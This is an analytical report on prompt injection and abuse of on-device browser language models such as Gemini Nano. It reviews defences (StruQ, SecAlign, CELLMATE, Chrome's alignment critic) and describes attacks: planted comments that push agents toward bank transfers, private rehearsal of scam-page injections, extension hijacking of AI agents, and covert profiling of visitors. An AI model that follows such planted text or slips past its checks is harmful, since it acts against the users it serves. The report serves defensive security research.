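Training the model to ignore instructions in outside content can reduce the first factor, the chance of a distorted output. *StruQ* (2024) proposed doing this in two steps. First, a program marks the boundary between the developer's instructions and the outside data with reserved tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot fake the boundary. The researchers then train the model on examples with instructions on both sides of the boundary, where the correct answer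 follows only the developer's instructions.

*SecAlign* (2024) kept the separation but changed the training. Each training example pairs an answer that does the user's task with one that follows the planted text, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Both methods reduce the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero. They differ more against automated attacks, in which a program searches for extra tokens that make the planted instruction work. The strongest of these succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on two undefended models, and SecAlign cut those rates to 1% and 8%.

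Attackers who design their search around the defence do far better. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) searched for tokens that draw the model's internal attention towards the planted instruction. They succeeded in 57% of cases against a SecAlign version of Llama-3 and in 75% against one of Mistral. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used intermediate versions of the model saved during the defensive training, and succeeded in up to 100% of cases against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. They tested three models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50 prompts each. Most of these tests asked the model only to print a certain word, so they measure distortion of the model's output, not what an application would do with it.

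An outsider would not normally have those intermediate versions, and a content attacker doesn't know the full prompt. But Yang and colleagues also found a single string of tokens that worked on 75% of prompts they had not used in the search. The same string worked 64% of the time on a separately released model with a newer version of the defence, although strings developed on more distant model families failed completely on that model. This kind of attack is more plausible against on-device models because the attacker has the same model as the victim. To run such a search on Gemini Nano, though, the attacker would first have to get its weights into a usable form.

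Defensive training can also make a model less useful. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end, and Chen and colleagues found that models learned to ignore the last instruction even when it came from the user. One 70-billion-parameter model dropped from completing 60% of AgentDojo's tasks to 6%. Their version, Meta-SecAlign, largely solves the problem by varying the position and training on the model's own answers. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced the success rate of simple planted instructions from 100% to 1%, and the model completed almost as many tool tasks as before. Attacks tailored to the model still succeeded 21% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter version and 47% against the 70-billion-parameter version.

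Web developers cannot apply any of these defenses to a built-in model. They can't retrain Gemini Nano, and the Prompt API has no role for marking outside content as text a defended model should distrust. Google or Microsoft would have to retrain the model and add that role, or use the training only in features where the browser maker writes the prompt.

### Limits on tools, requests and origins

Other defences are meant to reduce the second factor instead, on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow planted text. The simplest is to forbid certain actions, but this is hard to enforce when an agent works through clicks. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from navigating directly to a particular website, but the agent reached it by searching for the site and clicking on the result.

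CELLMATE therefore checks the HTTP requests that leave the browser. No matter how an agent fills in a form, the bank receives an instruction to move money only when the browser sends a particular request, so a rule can block that request or limit the amount. The checks stopped the attacks in a standard benchmark and made the agent 7% to 15% slower. The system needs a list of each site's requests and what they do, which the researchers hope site owners will write. It also doesn't track where data came from, so an agent with permission to post comments could still post what an attacker told it to.

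The defense in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) limits what each element of a page can make an agent do. The model sees one element at a time, and the surrounding program allows only actions that the element itself supports. A paragraph of text cannot submit a form in a browser, so it cannot make the agent submit one. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past the planning stage, and those could only trigger a request for the user's consent. With an ordinary agent, 73.1% got past that stage. The restrictions disrupted 3.7% of legitimate tasks.

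This system would probably trust Mint's comment, because it treats content from third-party scripts and frames as suspect but trusts what the site itself delivers, and a news site normally delivers its own comment section. The rule about paragraphs should still stop the transfer. However, both of Mint's attacks reached from one page to another, and Iqbal did not test attacks of that kind.

Gemini Nano has also been used as part of a defence. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) combines a local check in the browser, a larger model in the cloud, and fixed rules about which sites an agent may contact and which kinds of request it may send. Fewer than 1% of 1,000 attacks got through all three. The local check alone missed 86.9% of attacks that relied on the meaning of the text, but this is weak evidence about Nano's judgement, because the check looks for hidden text and does not try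 to understand it. Adding the cloud model also gives up the main privacy advantage of running on the device.

### Chrome's design for its own agent

Google combines several of these ideas in the agent it is building into Chrome, which is separate from the Prompt API. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, treats the model that plans the agent's actions as inherently vulnerable because it reads untrusted pages. Google trains that model on known attacks and uses spotlighting, marking outside content and telling the model not to take instructions from it. Google includes the other layers in case these defenses fail.

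A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page, so a comment cannot reach it directly. Chrome also restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task. The full design has one set of origins that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second set.

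Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, including banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to pause before purchases, payments and messages, although Parker says only that it "will try to." A classifier checks every page for injections while the agent works. Google tests the whole system with automated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for reporting serious breaches.

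Mint's transfer would face several of these obstacles. A bank's site is irrelevant to reading a technology article and would probably be on the list of sensitive sites, and the critic should detect that the user didn't ask for a payment. An attack closer to the user's task would be harder to catch, such as one that changes the account number after the user has asked the agent to pay a bill. Parker gives no success rates for attacks on the complete system, which rules out a comparison with the research prototypes.

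Iqbal identified a gap in the origin checks. Chrome hides frames loaded from unrelated sites, but text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the page, or that a reader posts as a comment, has the page's own origin and passes the checks. None of these protections cover users of an extension like Mint's, whose developer gets a model from the Prompt API and has to build every other safeguard.

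### Planted text in tool descriptions and results

Websites can also get text in front of an agent through WebMCP, a proposed browser interface that lets them offer their own tools to agents. An agent can then call a shop's search function, for example, without working through the site's menus. *Intent to Experiment*, Chromium's announcement of the WebMCP trial, notes that on-device models can call these tools through the Prompt API. WebMCP was still in trial as of October 2026, according to Google (2026), and its design could change.

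A model has to read a tool's name and description before using it, and it reads the result afterwards. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a presentation for Microsoft, identified both as routes for prompt injection. In guidance published on June 9, Google (2026) distinguished the same two routes. A hostile site can put instructions in a tool's description. A tool on an honest site can also return instructions written by a stranger, for example in customer reviews. Yu and Yeh (2026) add that an outside script on an honest site can register a malicious tool partway through a session.

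Google advises developers of agents to limit the length of results, restrict the agent to relevant origins and assume that a tool changes something unless its description clearly says otherwise. For spotlighting, it suggests either surrounding untrusted text with markers, which an attacker might imitate, or encoding the text in Base64, which hides any imitation markers. Base64 makes the text about a third longer, and a model as small as Gemini Nano may struggle to decode it reliably. Google tells developers to test how each method affects the quality of the answers.

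Google (2026) recommends that websites offering tools use labels to warn agents when a result contains outside content or an action has serious consequences. It also suggests keeping descriptions under 500 characters and results under 1,500. The labels can help honest sites protect their users, but a hostile site has no reason to label its tools truthfully. The length limits also do little to prevent attacks, because by Mint's estimate a few hundred characters are enough for one.

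## Chrome's on-device scam check reading a hostile page

In Chrome's scam check, Google writes the prompt, the scammer writes the entire page, and the model has no tools. Mint's attacker wrote only one comment on someone else's page, and the damage came from the tools the extension gave the model. Chrome's check launched in May 2025 on Gemini Nano. By October 2026 Google had moved it to a larger Gemini model on its own servers, so scammers could no longer test their pages privately against the model they had to fool.

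### How the check worked on the device

*Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) announced the check with Chrome 137. Tech support scams show fake security alerts to sell needless repairs or get remote access to the visitor's computer. Running a language model on every page would be slow, so Chrome ran it only when a page showed a trigger characteristic of these scams. Google's example was use of the keyboard lock API, which lets a page capture keys that normally control the browser or the operating system. Chromium's source code also has an option to start a scan when an image of the page resembles a known target.

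According to Chromium's code for the feature, Chrome then gave Gemini Nano the page's "inner text", which in browsers usually means the text a page displays, without HTML comments or metadata. The result contained a brand, an intent and the version of the model. *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, a post by the search marketing firm Dejan, reconstructs the prompt from a configuration file that Chrome stored on the user's disk. In this approximate version, Google asked the model to name the brand the page represented and state the page's intent in one sentence, but not to judge whether the page was a scam.

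Safe Browsing, the Google service that Chrome consults about dangerous sites, made that judgement. Chrome sent it the model's answers, which it combined with metadata and other intelligence about the site. If Safe Browsing judged the site to be a scam, Chrome showed a full-page warning. Only people who had switched on the Enhanced Protection setting got this check directly. Everyone else benefited later, when Google added newly discovered scam sites to its blocklists.

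Google used a local model because it can check the page a visitor actually sees, during the visit. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so it may be gone before Google's crawlers arrive. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and show the scam only to real visitors.

### The move to Google's servers

On October 20, 2026, Google announced that the analysis now runs on its servers (Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*). The check also covers fake antivirus pages and fake browser updates. The 2025 version worked only on compatible devices, but the new one is open to everyone with Enhanced Protection (Infobae, 2026, *Cómo activar en Chrome la protección con Gemini contra estafas en internet*).

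The model now returns "a scam likelihood score" along with the brand and the intent, according to Google's list, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (2026). Safe Browsing still makes the final decision, using the model's analysis, the domain's reputation and other evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (2026), Chrome sends page text only when a site shows high-confidence signs of a scam, and Google does not log it, keep it or train models on it.

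Google can still catch sites that show crawlers different content, because the text comes from the visitor's browser. Sending this text reduces privacy somewhat, although Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome* states that Enhanced Protection already sends the address of each site and a small sample of its content.

### What a scammer wants from the model

A scammer wants the model to describe the page as harmless. In the notation used earlier, the developer's instructions s come from Google, there is no user request u, and the outside content x is the page's text. The scammer is a content attacker with unusual advantages. The model read Mint's comment alongside an article and three other comments, but a scammer can write all of the page's text and knows roughly what Google will ask about it.

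But the page must still convince the visitor that the computer is infected, and the sentences that do this are also the model's best evidence of a scam. The scammer therefore has to add text that changes how the model interprets the page without making the visitor suspicious. Since the 2025 prompt asked for the page's intent, the added text could succeed by getting the model to summarise a fake virus alert as a training exercise, without addressing whether the page was a scam. The likelihood score added in 2026 gives scammers a more direct target.

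Bawa and co-authors at Google named prompt injection as a potential exploit they were studying with research colleagues. Three months later, Denicola called it "not a concern" for the Prompt API.

A successful attack can do little damage compared with a bank transfer, because the model cannot click, send messages or open other tabs. Chromium's worst-case rule assumes that the attacker controls the model's whole output. Even then, the attacker can falsify only the brand, the intent and now the score. At worst, the visitor doesn't see a warning that Chrome would otherwise have shown.

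How much harm this does depends on how Safe Browsing weighs the signals, which Google hasn't published. If a harmless reading has no effect on the decision, planted text leaves visitors as well protected as they were before the check existed. If it counts in the site's favour, planted text could also prevent a warning that the other evidence would have justified. The safer design is to let the model's output count against a site but never in its favour.

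### Rehearsal on a private copy

While the check ran on Gemini Nano, a scammer could install Chrome, let it download the same model, and try out wordings before publishing anything. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of fooling the model. A scammer who has to publish the first draft succeeds one time in ten. If the scammer can test 20 independent drafts in private, the chance of finding at least one that works is

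1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Real drafts are not independent, and the scammer would have had to allow for Chrome using different variants of the model and updating them. Still, Google would not have seen the drafts that failed. It could not have prevented this by hiding the model, because the weights were on every user's disk.

Testing against the server is slower and more conspicuous. The scammer has to put up a page and open it in a browser with Enhanced Protection, which sends Google the page's address and perhaps its text. The only feedback is whether a warning appears. If none does, the planted text may have worked, or the page may never have looked suspicious enough for Chrome to send its text. A scammer could practise on another Gemini model, but Yang and colleagues found that text tuned to one model can fail on a very different one.

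Google's reported reasons for the move were a more powerful model and wider coverage. Making rehearsal harder may have been a side effect.

Research on Apple's on-device model shows what private testing makes possible. Apple Intelligence includes a small on-device language model that, as AppleInsider notes, other companies' apps can use. Researchers at RSAC, which runs the RSA security conference, tested a prompt injection attack on this model with 100 random prompts and succeeded 76% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 83%.

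According to 9to5Mac, for each test the researchers drew a task from their own collection (such as correcting a text to American spelling), an ordinary paragraph from Wikipedia, and an offensive or harmful string that they wanted the model to produce. They then called the model through the operating system and checked the answer. Because the researchers supplied the tasks, the test measured Apple's model and its protections, not the prompts that Apple writes for features such as its writing tools. The test is only partly comparable to Chrome's check, where the vendor supplied both the model and the prompt.

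RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million Apple customers were already using vulnerable apps, and warned that attackers could manipulate data those apps can access, including health records and family videos. The 76% measures only how often the model produced the chosen string. An app would still have to do something harmful with that string, as Mint's extensions did.

The researchers told Apple about the attack on October 15, 2025, and Fox News reports, citing RSAC, that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The success rate applies to the earlier versions. Apple could send the fix to every device in a system update, and Google can do the same for Chrome. But because the model runs on the device, attackers also receive the update and can start testing attacks against it.

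### Experiments on models that detect phishing

No experiment discussed here tested Chrome's check. The closest large one used phishing pages, which imitate a known company to steal passwords. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages for ten brands, including Amazon, Google and WhatsApp. They wrote 25 messages to plant in the pages and chose eight places to put them. Each combination of brand, message and place made one page, for a total of 2,000. They then gave four models the HTML, a screenshot and the address of each page and asked whether it was phishing. Without planted text, all four models recognised every page as phishing.

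The table shows how often planted text defeated them. The basic prompt only asked for a verdict. The detailed prompt explained how to examine the domain, the page's appearance and its code. The full defence, InjectDefuser, marks the page as untrusted, can supply the brand's real domains, and checks the format of the answer.

| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
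| Basic prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

Koide and colleagues did not tune these messages to each model, so scammers may not need to test their messages much beforehand. Presenting the page as legitimate, for example as research or security training, worked best. With the basic prompt, it succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast.

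The researchers also took 25 real phishing sites that all four models had identified correctly and planted text in each site in nine different ways. With the basic prompt, the attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time on GPT-5 and between 67.1% and 77.8% of the time on the other three models. InjectDefuser reduced the success rate to 8.9% on GPT-5, but only to 48.0% on Llama 4.

These rates are a poor estimate for Chrome. Koide and colleagues counted a refusal or a garbled answer as a success for the attacker, because either would break an automated system. Chromium's code has a separate result for a failed scan, so Google can at least tell a broken answer from a harmless one. The attacks also worked best in metadata, comments and hidden elements, and inner text normally leaves most of these out. On the other hand, the models in the study were probably all much more capable than Gemini Nano. The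 closest relative, Google's Gemma 3, had 27 billion parameters, while Nano's larger variant has 4 billion.

In one of the smaller tests, which was closer to what Google asked Nano to do, the models had to name the brand on a page from a screenshot containing faint planted text. The attack succeeded on five of 40 pages with GPT-5, two with Grok 4 Fast and one with each of the other two models. Naming a brand seems harder to disrupt than giving a verdict, though 40 pages is a small sample and the attackers could use only text visible in the image.

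InjectDefuser also made some models flag too many harmless sites. On 250 ordinary websites, Gemma 3's false alarm rate rose from 6.5% with the basic prompt to 25.2%, while GPT-5's stayed below 2%. People would soon ignore a browser's warnings if it flagged a quarter of harmless sites. The comparison supports Google's decision to use a stronger model on a server, at least if that model behaves more like GPT-5 than like Gemma.

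*Browser Immune System (BIS)* (Mayoral-Vilches and Worrel, 2026) tested an extension that runs a security model of 4 billion parameters in the browser. The extension correctly judged seven of eight artificial sites, six of which were malicious. The model answers yes-or-no questions about parts of a page without writing any text, which leaves an attacker little output to manipulate. But the researchers traced one of its errors to a comment in a test page that described the page itself, apparently without being intended as an attack. Two of the model's seven questions also produced false alarms on ordinary scripts and login forms.

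### How much a second signal restores

Let r be the share of all scam pages that the model catches when nobody tries to fool it. This already excludes pages that never set off a trigger. If every scam page contains planted text, and the text defeats the model with probability q, the share caught falls to

r(1 − q)

With r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model catches 40% of scam pages instead of 80%. If only a fraction a of scam pages contain planted text, the share it catches is r(1 − aq). Currently, a is probably small, because Khodayari and colleagues found few injections of any kind on the web. But it could rise quickly, because scammers can reuse the same text on many sites.

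Now add a second signal, such as the domain's reputation, that catches a share d of scam pages and doesn't depend on the page's text. If either signal is enough for a warning and the two miss pages independently, the share caught is

1 − (1 − r(1 − q))(1 − d)

Planted text now makes the check miss a further rq(1 − d) of all scam pages, instead of rq. The next table keeps r at 0.8, which is an invented figure because Google has not published one. Google's claim that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer compares the number of warnings shown, as Help Net Security explains, so it does not give a value for r. The middle values of q are close to the basic-prompt results for GPT-5 and Gemma 3.

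| q | Model alone | With a second signal, d = 0.6 | With a second signal, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 92% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 79% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 28% | 71% | 35% |
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 10% |

A good second signal recovers most of the loss. But domain reputation may be closer to the last column for the pages that matter here. Google introduced the model to catch sites that exist for only a few minutes, and a domain that new has hardly any reputation. The two signals would tend to miss the same pages, so they would not be independent as assumed.

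The result also depends on how Safe Browsing combines the two signals. If it required both before showing a warning, to reduce false alarms, a page that fooled the model would never produce a warning, whatever the second signal showed. With r = 0.8, q = 0.5 and d = 0.6, planted text would cut the share of scam pages that produce a warning from 48% to 24%. Google's new lower tier of warnings may help. Chrome now shows a milder notice for sites that are merely suspicious and reserves the red screen for confident verdicts, so a page that fooled the model might still get a notice based on weaker evidence from elsewhere. Google has not published the thresholds or said how the owner of an honest site could contest a mistake.

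The most useful extra signals come from things a scam needs in order to work, such as the infrastructure behind the page. *New anti-phishing system finds scam networks by mapping domains, IPs, and certificates*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes PhishLumos, a research system that starts from a single link and looks for other sites that share its servers or certificates. In tests on 103 real campaigns, it identified malicious activity an average of eight days before experts had verified it. Renting new servers to avoid this costs a scammer more than adding a paragraph to a page.

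Chrome's new defence against ClickFix uses another such signal. In a ClickFix scam, the page tells visitors to fix an invented problem by copying a command and running it on their computer. When an Enhanced Protection user copies a suspicious command, Chrome removes personal data from it and sends it to Safe Browsing. The page's text can describe it as a training exercise, but the scam still requires the visitor to copy a harmful command.

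## Scripts that run the model on a page's visitors

An attacker whose script runs inside the page has the page's rights, so unlike the commenter and the scammer, they don't have to wait for someone else to pass their text to a model. The script can change the text that the page's own code is about to send, or open a session and call the model itself.

On the page that summarises boot reviews, a hostile statistics script could add a sentence to one of the forty reviews just before the shop's code collects them. The script's author would then be a content attacker, but much better informed than the rival bootmaker. The script can read the shop's instructions in the page's code and the shopper's question in the text box, tailor the added sentence to both, and record the resulting summary.

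The browser security firm LayerX demonstrated this role on chatbots. The box where a user types a prompt is typically part of the web page, so code in the page can reach it, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that any browser extension, even one without special permissions, could read the prompt and add instructions to it. LayerX tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, which are all cloud services. The firm worried most about chatbots that hold confidential company information, because an added instruction could extract it. A session with Gemini Nano holds only what the page has put into it, so an attacker would gain much less from the same method.

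A script that can write a false summary into the page has little reason to manipulate the model into producing one. Manipulating the model makes more sense when the program that acts on its answer has permissions the script lacks. Mint's agents could click buttons in a bank tab, which no script on the news site could do, so a script there could gain by planting text for an agent, just as the commenter did. A false summary from the model may also be harder to trace, since the shop's staff could take it for an ordinary mistake. In most other situations, the script is more useful to its author for calling the model directly.

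### What Permissions Policy stops

By default, Permissions Policy blocks third-party code in a cross-origin iframe from accessing the model. The blogger Voss calls this the only permission boundary in the design and points out that it separates frames from each other, not the site from its user.

The policy covers a whole document, so a shop cannot let its own code use the model while blocking a statistics script on the same page. The TAG raised a further objection in November 2025, when Cáceres wrote that the policy was not enough because the top-level site could itself misuse the visitor's computer or grant access to a third party it should not trust. For example, an advertising company could pay more to sites that give its frames access.

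A shop that uses the model can reduce its exposure by moving advertisements from its own document into cross-origin frames. Analytics scripts are harder to move because they have to observe the page.

### Labelling what visitors read and type

A profiling script would take text from the page, such as a message the visitor is writing on a health forum, and send it to the model with a response constraint that lists the permitted labels. The model would return one of them, perhaps the name of an illness or "none". The script would then send only that label to its author's server, so a company that scans outgoing traffic for confidential text would not find any in what the script sends.

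Or Eshed of LayerX gave a talk titled *From Prompt to Pwn* at the RSA Conference in March 2026. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) reports that the talk showed how web pages and extensions can abuse Gemini Nano through the Prompt API. Arazi (2026), also of LayerX, gave a related talk in Prague a month later on turning browsers into "AI exploitation platforms".

Fleshman and Lucas, of the US Army Cyber Institute and Nvidia, measured what Nano can do for an attacker who has already broken into the computer. Because this attacker reaches the model through a web page that calls the Prompt API, the accuracy figures also apply to a website's script, although the script can't read the files on the visitor's disk.

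Most of the results are F1 scores. If precision P is the share of flagged items that really belong in the category, and recall R is the share of such items that the model flags, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Task for Gemini Nano | Test material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detect whether an email contains any personal data | Enron emails | F1 0.92 |
| Detect contact details, financial data or government identifiers | Enron emails | F1 0.74 |
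| Name the types of personal data | Enron emails | F1 0.68 |
| Detect files that contain a password or key, among files with convincing decoys | Source code | F1 0.77 |
| The same, among ordinary files | Source code | F1 0.91 |
| Name the type of password or key | Source code | F1 0.68 |
| Recognise what a photograph shows | 250 images in ten categories | 98% correct |

The score of 0.74 is probably the most relevant to profiling. If precision and recall were equal, about a quarter of the flags would have been wrong, and the model would have missed about a quarter of the messages it should have flagged. The email scores measure only how often Nano agreed with another language model that specialises in detecting personal data, because that model supplied the "correct" labels.

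On the source code, Nano found 93% of the files with a secret. Half the files in the harder test set contained one, and precision was 0.65, so Nano also flagged about half of the harmless files. A script's author could expect similar false alarms wherever ordinary text resembles the script's target.

Finding personal data is also a different task from inferring facts about a person, since a message can suggest an illness or a divorce without containing any identifier. Fleshman and Lucas tested only the first task, and Nano did best on names, email addresses and phone numbers, with scores between 0.77 and 0.92. A script can find most email addresses and phone numbers with a simple text pattern and no model. The results make it plausible that Nano could infer traits from what people write, but they do not show how well.

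Even an accurate model would produce many false labels for rare traits. Let b be the share of visitors who have the trait, h the probability that the model answers yes for someone who has it, and f the probability that it answers yes for someone who doesn't. The share of yes answers that are correct is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 2% of a forum's visitors have a certain illness and the model is right nine times out of ten both for them and for everyone else, so that h = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Only about 16% of the yes answers would be correct. If the script checked two messages from each visitor and counted only those with two yes answers, the figure would rise to about 62%, provided that the errors were independent, which they often would not be. For example, the model would probably be wrong both times about someone who writes every day about a parent's illness.

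An advertiser might tolerate such errors, since showing an ad to the wrong person costs little. Visitors risk more harm, because a false label can stay attached to them just as a true one can.

Speed would not be much of an obstacle. On the researchers' laptop, Nano took about 1.4 seconds per prompt with the graphics processor and 3.7 seconds without it. A session held 9,216 tokens, or around 7,000 English words, which is more than most visitors type on a page. A single prompt can also request several labels, because the response constraint can describe a list of answers.

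Nano suits attackers who want to process a great deal of text cheaply, or whose scripts run on pages where someone would notice the raw text leaving. Attackers who are willing to pay for a much stronger model on a server, and who don't mind sending the text across the network, have little use for it.

### Answering other people's prompts

A site could also use its visitors' computers to answer prompts unrelated to those visitors. While someone reads an article, a script could fetch prompts from the site's server, run them on the visitor's copy of Nano and send back the answers. The site's owner could sell the answers or use them in another product, and the visitors would supply the electricity and processing time.

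The TAG compared this to cryptomining, in which a web page uses visitors' processors to earn cryptocurrency. Its members were ambivalent about whether it is always wrong for a site to shift its computing to visitors' devices. As Cáceres described their view, it seems inappropriate for a wealthy site that already makes money from its users, perhaps by showing them advertisements, but appropriate for a hobby site with no revenue. Pages can already run heavy computations without the Prompt API, through JavaScript, WebAssembly and WebGPU, and the TAG would have accepted a reference to whatever protections browsers use in those cases.

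Denicola had replied to an earlier version of the concern by citing the instruction to browsers, in the shared-resources section of *Writing Assistance APIs*, to prevent one page from monopolizing the model. The TAG objected that this answers a different problem. The section covers interference, where one page's prompts slow down another's. If only one page is open, it can run the model for an hour without slowing any other, and the visitor still pays for the electricity. A queue that shares the model fairly between pages wouldn't prevent this, but a limit on each page's total use would help with both problems.

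The size of the incentive can be estimated. Let V be the number of visits to a site in a day, e the share of visits from computers that have the model, t the average length of a visit in seconds, and d the seconds needed per prompt. If the script runs throughout each visit, the site collects

N = V · e · t / d

answers a day. Suppose a site has 100,000 visits averaging two minutes, and a fifth of them come from computers with the model. The visitors supply about 667 hours of computing. At the speeds that Fleshman and Lucas measured, this yields between 650,000 and 1.7 million short answers. If a small cloud model charged 10 cents per thousand answers (an assumed price), the same work would cost between $65 and $170.

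That is a modest return for a site with so many visitors, and the arrangement has other drawbacks. Any visitor can read the prompts, so it doesn't suit confidential work. Larger models also give better answers than those that run on visitors' devices. Finally, a visitor can send back false answers. Cryptomining scripts don't have this problem, because a server can easily check whether a submitted result is valid.

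Avoiding a provider's supervision may be a stronger motive than saving money. Fleshman and Lucas note that an intruder who uses a local model needs no account key that a provider could cancel and has no provider watching for abuse. The same is true of someone who generates spam on the devices of a site's visitors. Nano may refuse some requests, but nobody would notice that thousands of similar ones had come from the same source.

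Visitors could lose more if browsers passed prompts to cloud models, which the API's designers also want to allow. The TAG worried that sites could then use up a visitor's paid AI subscription, as "a form of subtle (and inefficient) micropayment". The script would get a far better model than Nano, and the visitor's loss would no longer depend on the speed of their computer. The TAG asked the designers how users could push back, and argued that users should decide how much of their quota a site may use.

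### Extensions and code already on the machine

A malicious extension can run its script on every site a user visits, and attackers have bought existing extensions to do this. In February 2026, the new owner of QuickLens, a Chrome extension with 7,000 users, released an update that fetched JavaScript from an outside server every five minutes and ran it on every page the user loaded. The Hacker News' *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious After Ownership Transfer* (2026) reports that a second extension, ShotBird, apparently controlled by the same attacker, captured whatever its users typed into web forms. Neither attack involved a language model. The captured text could have included passwords and card numbers, which are worth more to a thief than Nano's classification of them.

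The QuickLens update also removed security headers from websites' responses. An extension that can do this could presumably remove the Permissions Policy header that a site uses to block its own pages from using the model, so the policy offers little protection against such an extension.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw (CVE-2026-0628) in the side panel where Chrome displays its built-in Gemini assistant. Once the user had opened the panel, an extension with basic permissions could inject code into it and use it to switch on the camera and microphone, read local files and take screenshots of other sites. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026.

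The same extension could also change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab. Unit 42 does not count that as a flaw, because Chrome lets extensions modify web pages. Inside the panel, however, Chrome gives the Gemini page powers that no normal website has, and the extension gained them too. By Unit 42's reasoning, an extension that calls Nano from a page it is allowed to modify is using Chrome as designed.

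In September 2026, the firm Forever Security reported variants of this attack on five products: Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and the Claude in Chrome extension. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that in each product, a model on the company's servers directs a component in the browser that can act for the user. This component accepts commands only from certain trusted web pages. The researchers' extension took over such a page and sent its own commands, which let it control the agent in every product except Chrome. In Chrome and Comet, it could read local files.

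In the terms used here, the extension turned its author from a content attacker into a calling attacker. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* makes the same contrast. In what the researchers call "prompt forcing", the attacker sends the agent a complete request instead of hiding an instruction in text the model may read. The researchers had Comet's agent summarise the last five emails in a test account and send the summary to another address. These were demonstrations, and each required the victim to have the extension installed. They are also limited evidence about on-device models, because the hijacked assistants ran in the cloud and their power came from the privileges of the browser part. Nano, called through the Prompt API, can only return text to the script that called it.

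Chrome's threat model excludes an attacker whose program already runs on the machine as the user, on the grounds that such code "can do anything you can do". Fleshman and Lucas told Google that such a program can bypass the click required before the model downloads. Google marked the report "Won't Fix".

The two researchers also tested how much such an intruder could delegate to Nano. They simulated a theft in which the model had to read a password from a photograph of a desk, unlock an archive, find the file with a private key and copy it. The model succeeded in 60% of trials when given only a general goal, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a checklist of completed steps. In most of the failures, it misread the password at first and then ran out of steps. A web page cannot open archives on the visitor's disk, so the result does not apply directly to websites. But it does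 suggest that Nano is worse at planning than at carrying out short, explicit tasks, which are the only kind a profiling script would give it.

### Consent, indicators and limits

Google argues on Chrome for Developers that running AI in the browser protects users' data and gives faster responses. Both benefits are reasons to make the model easy to use. A site needs no permission from the browser to send a visitor's text to a cloud model. If Chrome showed a permission prompt only for the local model, many developers would presumably choose the cloud, and more text would leave the device. The argument is good where developers are honest. It is weaker for an included script whose author could not risk sending the text out, because that author can analyse the text only with the local model.

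On October 27, 2026, Opera released a preview of WebAI, a proposed standard that gives websites and extensions access to local models for generating text, classifying it and searching by meaning. The models include Google's Gemma and, on Macs, Apple's own (Shivam, 2026, *Your browser could run AI locally*). Users control access through permissions for each site (Vargas, 2026, *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*), and model downloads are opt-in (Levytam, 2026, *Opera Brings On-Device AI to Websites and Extensions on Mac*). TrendAI found that Chrome, by contrast, downloads a 4.27 GB model to qualifying desktops without asking the user. The Next Web (2026) argued that silent installs by legitimate companies make it harder for people to spot malware that behaves similarly.

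Asking users before downloading a model does not let them control which sites use it. The TAG suggested that the browser ask first, and state the model's size and the disk space that would remain. This would have addressed the complaint about silent installation, but agreeing to the download would have made the model available to every site the user visited later, including sites they would have refused.

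A permission for each site would close that gap by stopping an unfamiliar site from using a model that another site had caused to be downloaded. It would also make unpaid computation harder to hide, since a news site, for example, would have to explain why it needed the model. It would do little against injected scripts, because browsers normally grant permissions to a whole site. Once a shopper lets a shop use the model for its review summaries, the statistics script on the same page can use it too. People who see many permission prompts also tend to approve them without reading them.

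Fleshman and Lucas recommend showing users when the model is running, as browsers already do for the camera and microphone. An indicator would help against unpaid computation, which has to run for minutes to be useful to the attacker. Users could see the indicator on a page with no AI features and close the tab. It would help less against profiling, which might take a single prompt lasting 1.4 seconds. On a page with a genuine summary feature, users couldn't tell whether the feature or a profiling script had triggered the indicator.

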